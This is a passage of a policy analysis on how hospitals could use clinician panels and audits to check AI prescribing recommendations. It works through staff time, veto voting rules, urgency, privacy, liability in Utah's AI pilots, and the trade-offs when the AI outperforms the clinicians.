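Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day and clinicians disagree on 30% of them, close to the average of about 33% across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. The table allows three minutes per judgment, which may be enough for a simple renewal but is too short for a complex patient.

| Task | Judgments per day | Clinician hours per day |
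|---|---|---|
| One clinician judges every case before seeing the AI's answer | 1,000 | 50 |
| One colleague settles the 300 disagreements | 300 | 15 |
| Three colleagues settle the 300 disagreements | 900 | 45 |
| Three clinicians judge every case | 3,000 | 150 |
| Three auditors check 150 agreed cases a month | 15 | 0.75 |

The first 50 hours are not all extra work if clinicians already assess these patients. But if they currently glance at the AI's recommendation and accept it, forming their own view first will take longer. The colleague's 15 hours are extra, about a working day for two full-time clinicians, and would rise to 50 hours at ten minutes per judgment.

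The hospital can save time by reserving panels for the most dangerous decisions. If 30 of the 300 disagreements involve a dangerous drug, three colleagues could judge each of those, and one could judge each of the rest. This would take 18 hours, instead of the 45 needed for three people to judge every disagreement.

Audits take less time. The 150 cases take 22.5 hours a month, and if the three auditors spend ten minutes together on each of 23 flagged cases, that adds 11.5 hours of their combined time. The total is 34 hours a month, or a little over one hour a day.

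Even these hours may be hard to find where AI is most attractive. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A live panel would use up the physician time that the AI is supposed to free. Several small hospitals could share a panel, which would also bring in clinicians with different habits and training.

### One objection or a majority?

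The right voting rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common dangerous recommendations are. Suppose ten of every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and three clinicians each object to 80% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones, with unrelated errors.

| Rule for stopping an order | Dangerous orders stopped (of 10) | Safe orders stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One objection | 9.9 | 268 |
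| Two objections | 9.0 | 28 |

Letting one person stop an order catches about one more dangerous order but holds up 240 more safe ones. It is worthwhile only if carrying out a dangerous order does at least 250 times as much harm as a needless stop. That could be true if the order is for a potentially fatal overdose and a needless stop delays treatment by an hour.

If one order in ten is dangerous, the figure falls to about 23. A hospital should therefore limit the single-objection rule to a short list of high-risk drugs and unusual doses. For a reversible choice, such as trying one acne cream before another, a majority is enough.

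Under some existing safeguards, a single objection is enough to prompt another review or block an action. Any pharmacist can send a prescription renewal approved by Doctronic's AI to a physician, and the EU's rule on biometric matches bars action unless two people confirm the match.

Stopping a treatment isn't always the safe choice, though. If an AI recommends antibiotics for a patient who may have sepsis, one mistaken objection could delay a drug the patient urgently needs. If the AI recommends withholding antibiotics, a clinician should be able to challenge that just as easily. The hospital has to decide, for each kind of treatment, what happens until a disagreement is resolved.

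### Urgency, privacy and liability

In an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone, so the treating clinician should act and let a panel review the decision later. For decisions that can wait a little, the hospital can set a deadline and specify what happens if nobody answers in time. Utah has so far kept emergency and acute care out of its pilots.

Pooling also means that more people see a patient's record. A hospital can limit this by using its own staff, but they are more likely to share the AI user's habits. Clinicians elsewhere would be more independent, but they may have to work from records without identifying details. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to de-identify individual records before giving them to outside auditors. De-identification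 can remove facts an auditor needs, such as the exact dates of earlier treatments, and it is hard to do for a photograph of a face.

When several people contribute to a decision, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. In Utah's pilots, each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even at stages when no physician reviews it first. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals if they have no direct contact with the patient, but patients can still sue. Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself, and Nolla's contract bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

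Pooling increases the number of people a patient might blame. If two clinicians outvote a third who was right, the patient's lawyer will want to see the third clinician's objection. Fear of this could lead a hospital to stop recording objections, which would make its audits useless. Many US states protect some peer-review records from use in malpractice cases, so an American hospital should check before it starts whether its audits qualify for this protection.

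The hospital should also put in writing who is responsible for what. The developer can be responsible for defects in the AI, the hospital for the voting rule and adequate staffing, and the signing clinician for the final order. Panel members would be responsible only for judging with reasonable care. Courts may not follow this division exactly, but a hospital that had not assigned responsibilities in advance would be in a worse position.

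### What if the AI is better than the clinicians?

As AI improves, clinicians who can overrule it will increasingly replace right answers with wrong ones. This is the most serious objection to a live check, and better training for clinicians only partly answers it. The table applies the tie-breaker procedure to 1,000 yes-or-no cases, assuming that clinicians are right 75% of the time and that errors are unrelated.

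| AI's accuracy | Disagreements with the first clinician | Share in which the AI is wrong | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 325 | 35% | 84 | 53 |
| 95% | 275 | 14% | 28 | 59 |
| 99% | 255 | 3% | 6 | 62 |

With the best AI in the table, the clinicians overrule about 11 right answers for every wrong one they correct. They also save little time, because most disagreements now come from their own errors. At three minutes per judgment, the tie-breakers spend about 12 minutes for each error they correct when the AI is right 85% of the time, and well over two hours when it is right 99% of the time.

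Some of those six corrections might still prevent a death, while many of the 62 mistakes might do no lasting harm. A hospital shouldn't assume this, but it can check by recording every override, along with the AI's answer, the clinicians' answers and what happened to the patient. If the clinicians are right in ten of 100 overrides, the veto makes sense only where letting an AI error through is more than nine times as harmful as overruling a correct answer. A hundred overrides give only a rough estimate, since the true share of overrides in which the clinicians are right could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

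When clinicians override the AI, patient outcomes are better at showing who was right about a diagnosis than about a drug. If two treatments are both acceptable and nobody knows which is better, a randomised trial could compare following the AI with following the clinicians. Such a trial would be unethical for rare overdoses, so the hospital would have to rely on what doctors already know about the drug.

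The other reply is to use pools mainly for audits. When an auditor disagrees with an AI that is usually right, the objection starts an investigation, and the patient's treatment changes only if the investigation confirms an error. The auditors shouldn't see the AI's reasons before judging, but they can read them during the investigation and may find that the AI noticed something they missed.

Audits come too late for some patients, so it is still worth letting a clinician veto a recommendation before it is carried out when the harm could be severe and irreversible, as with a tenfold overdose. The hospital should keep reviewing these vetoes. If clinicians repeatedly stop doses that later prove to have been right, the hospital could shorten the list of drugs that one objection can stop, or require two objections.
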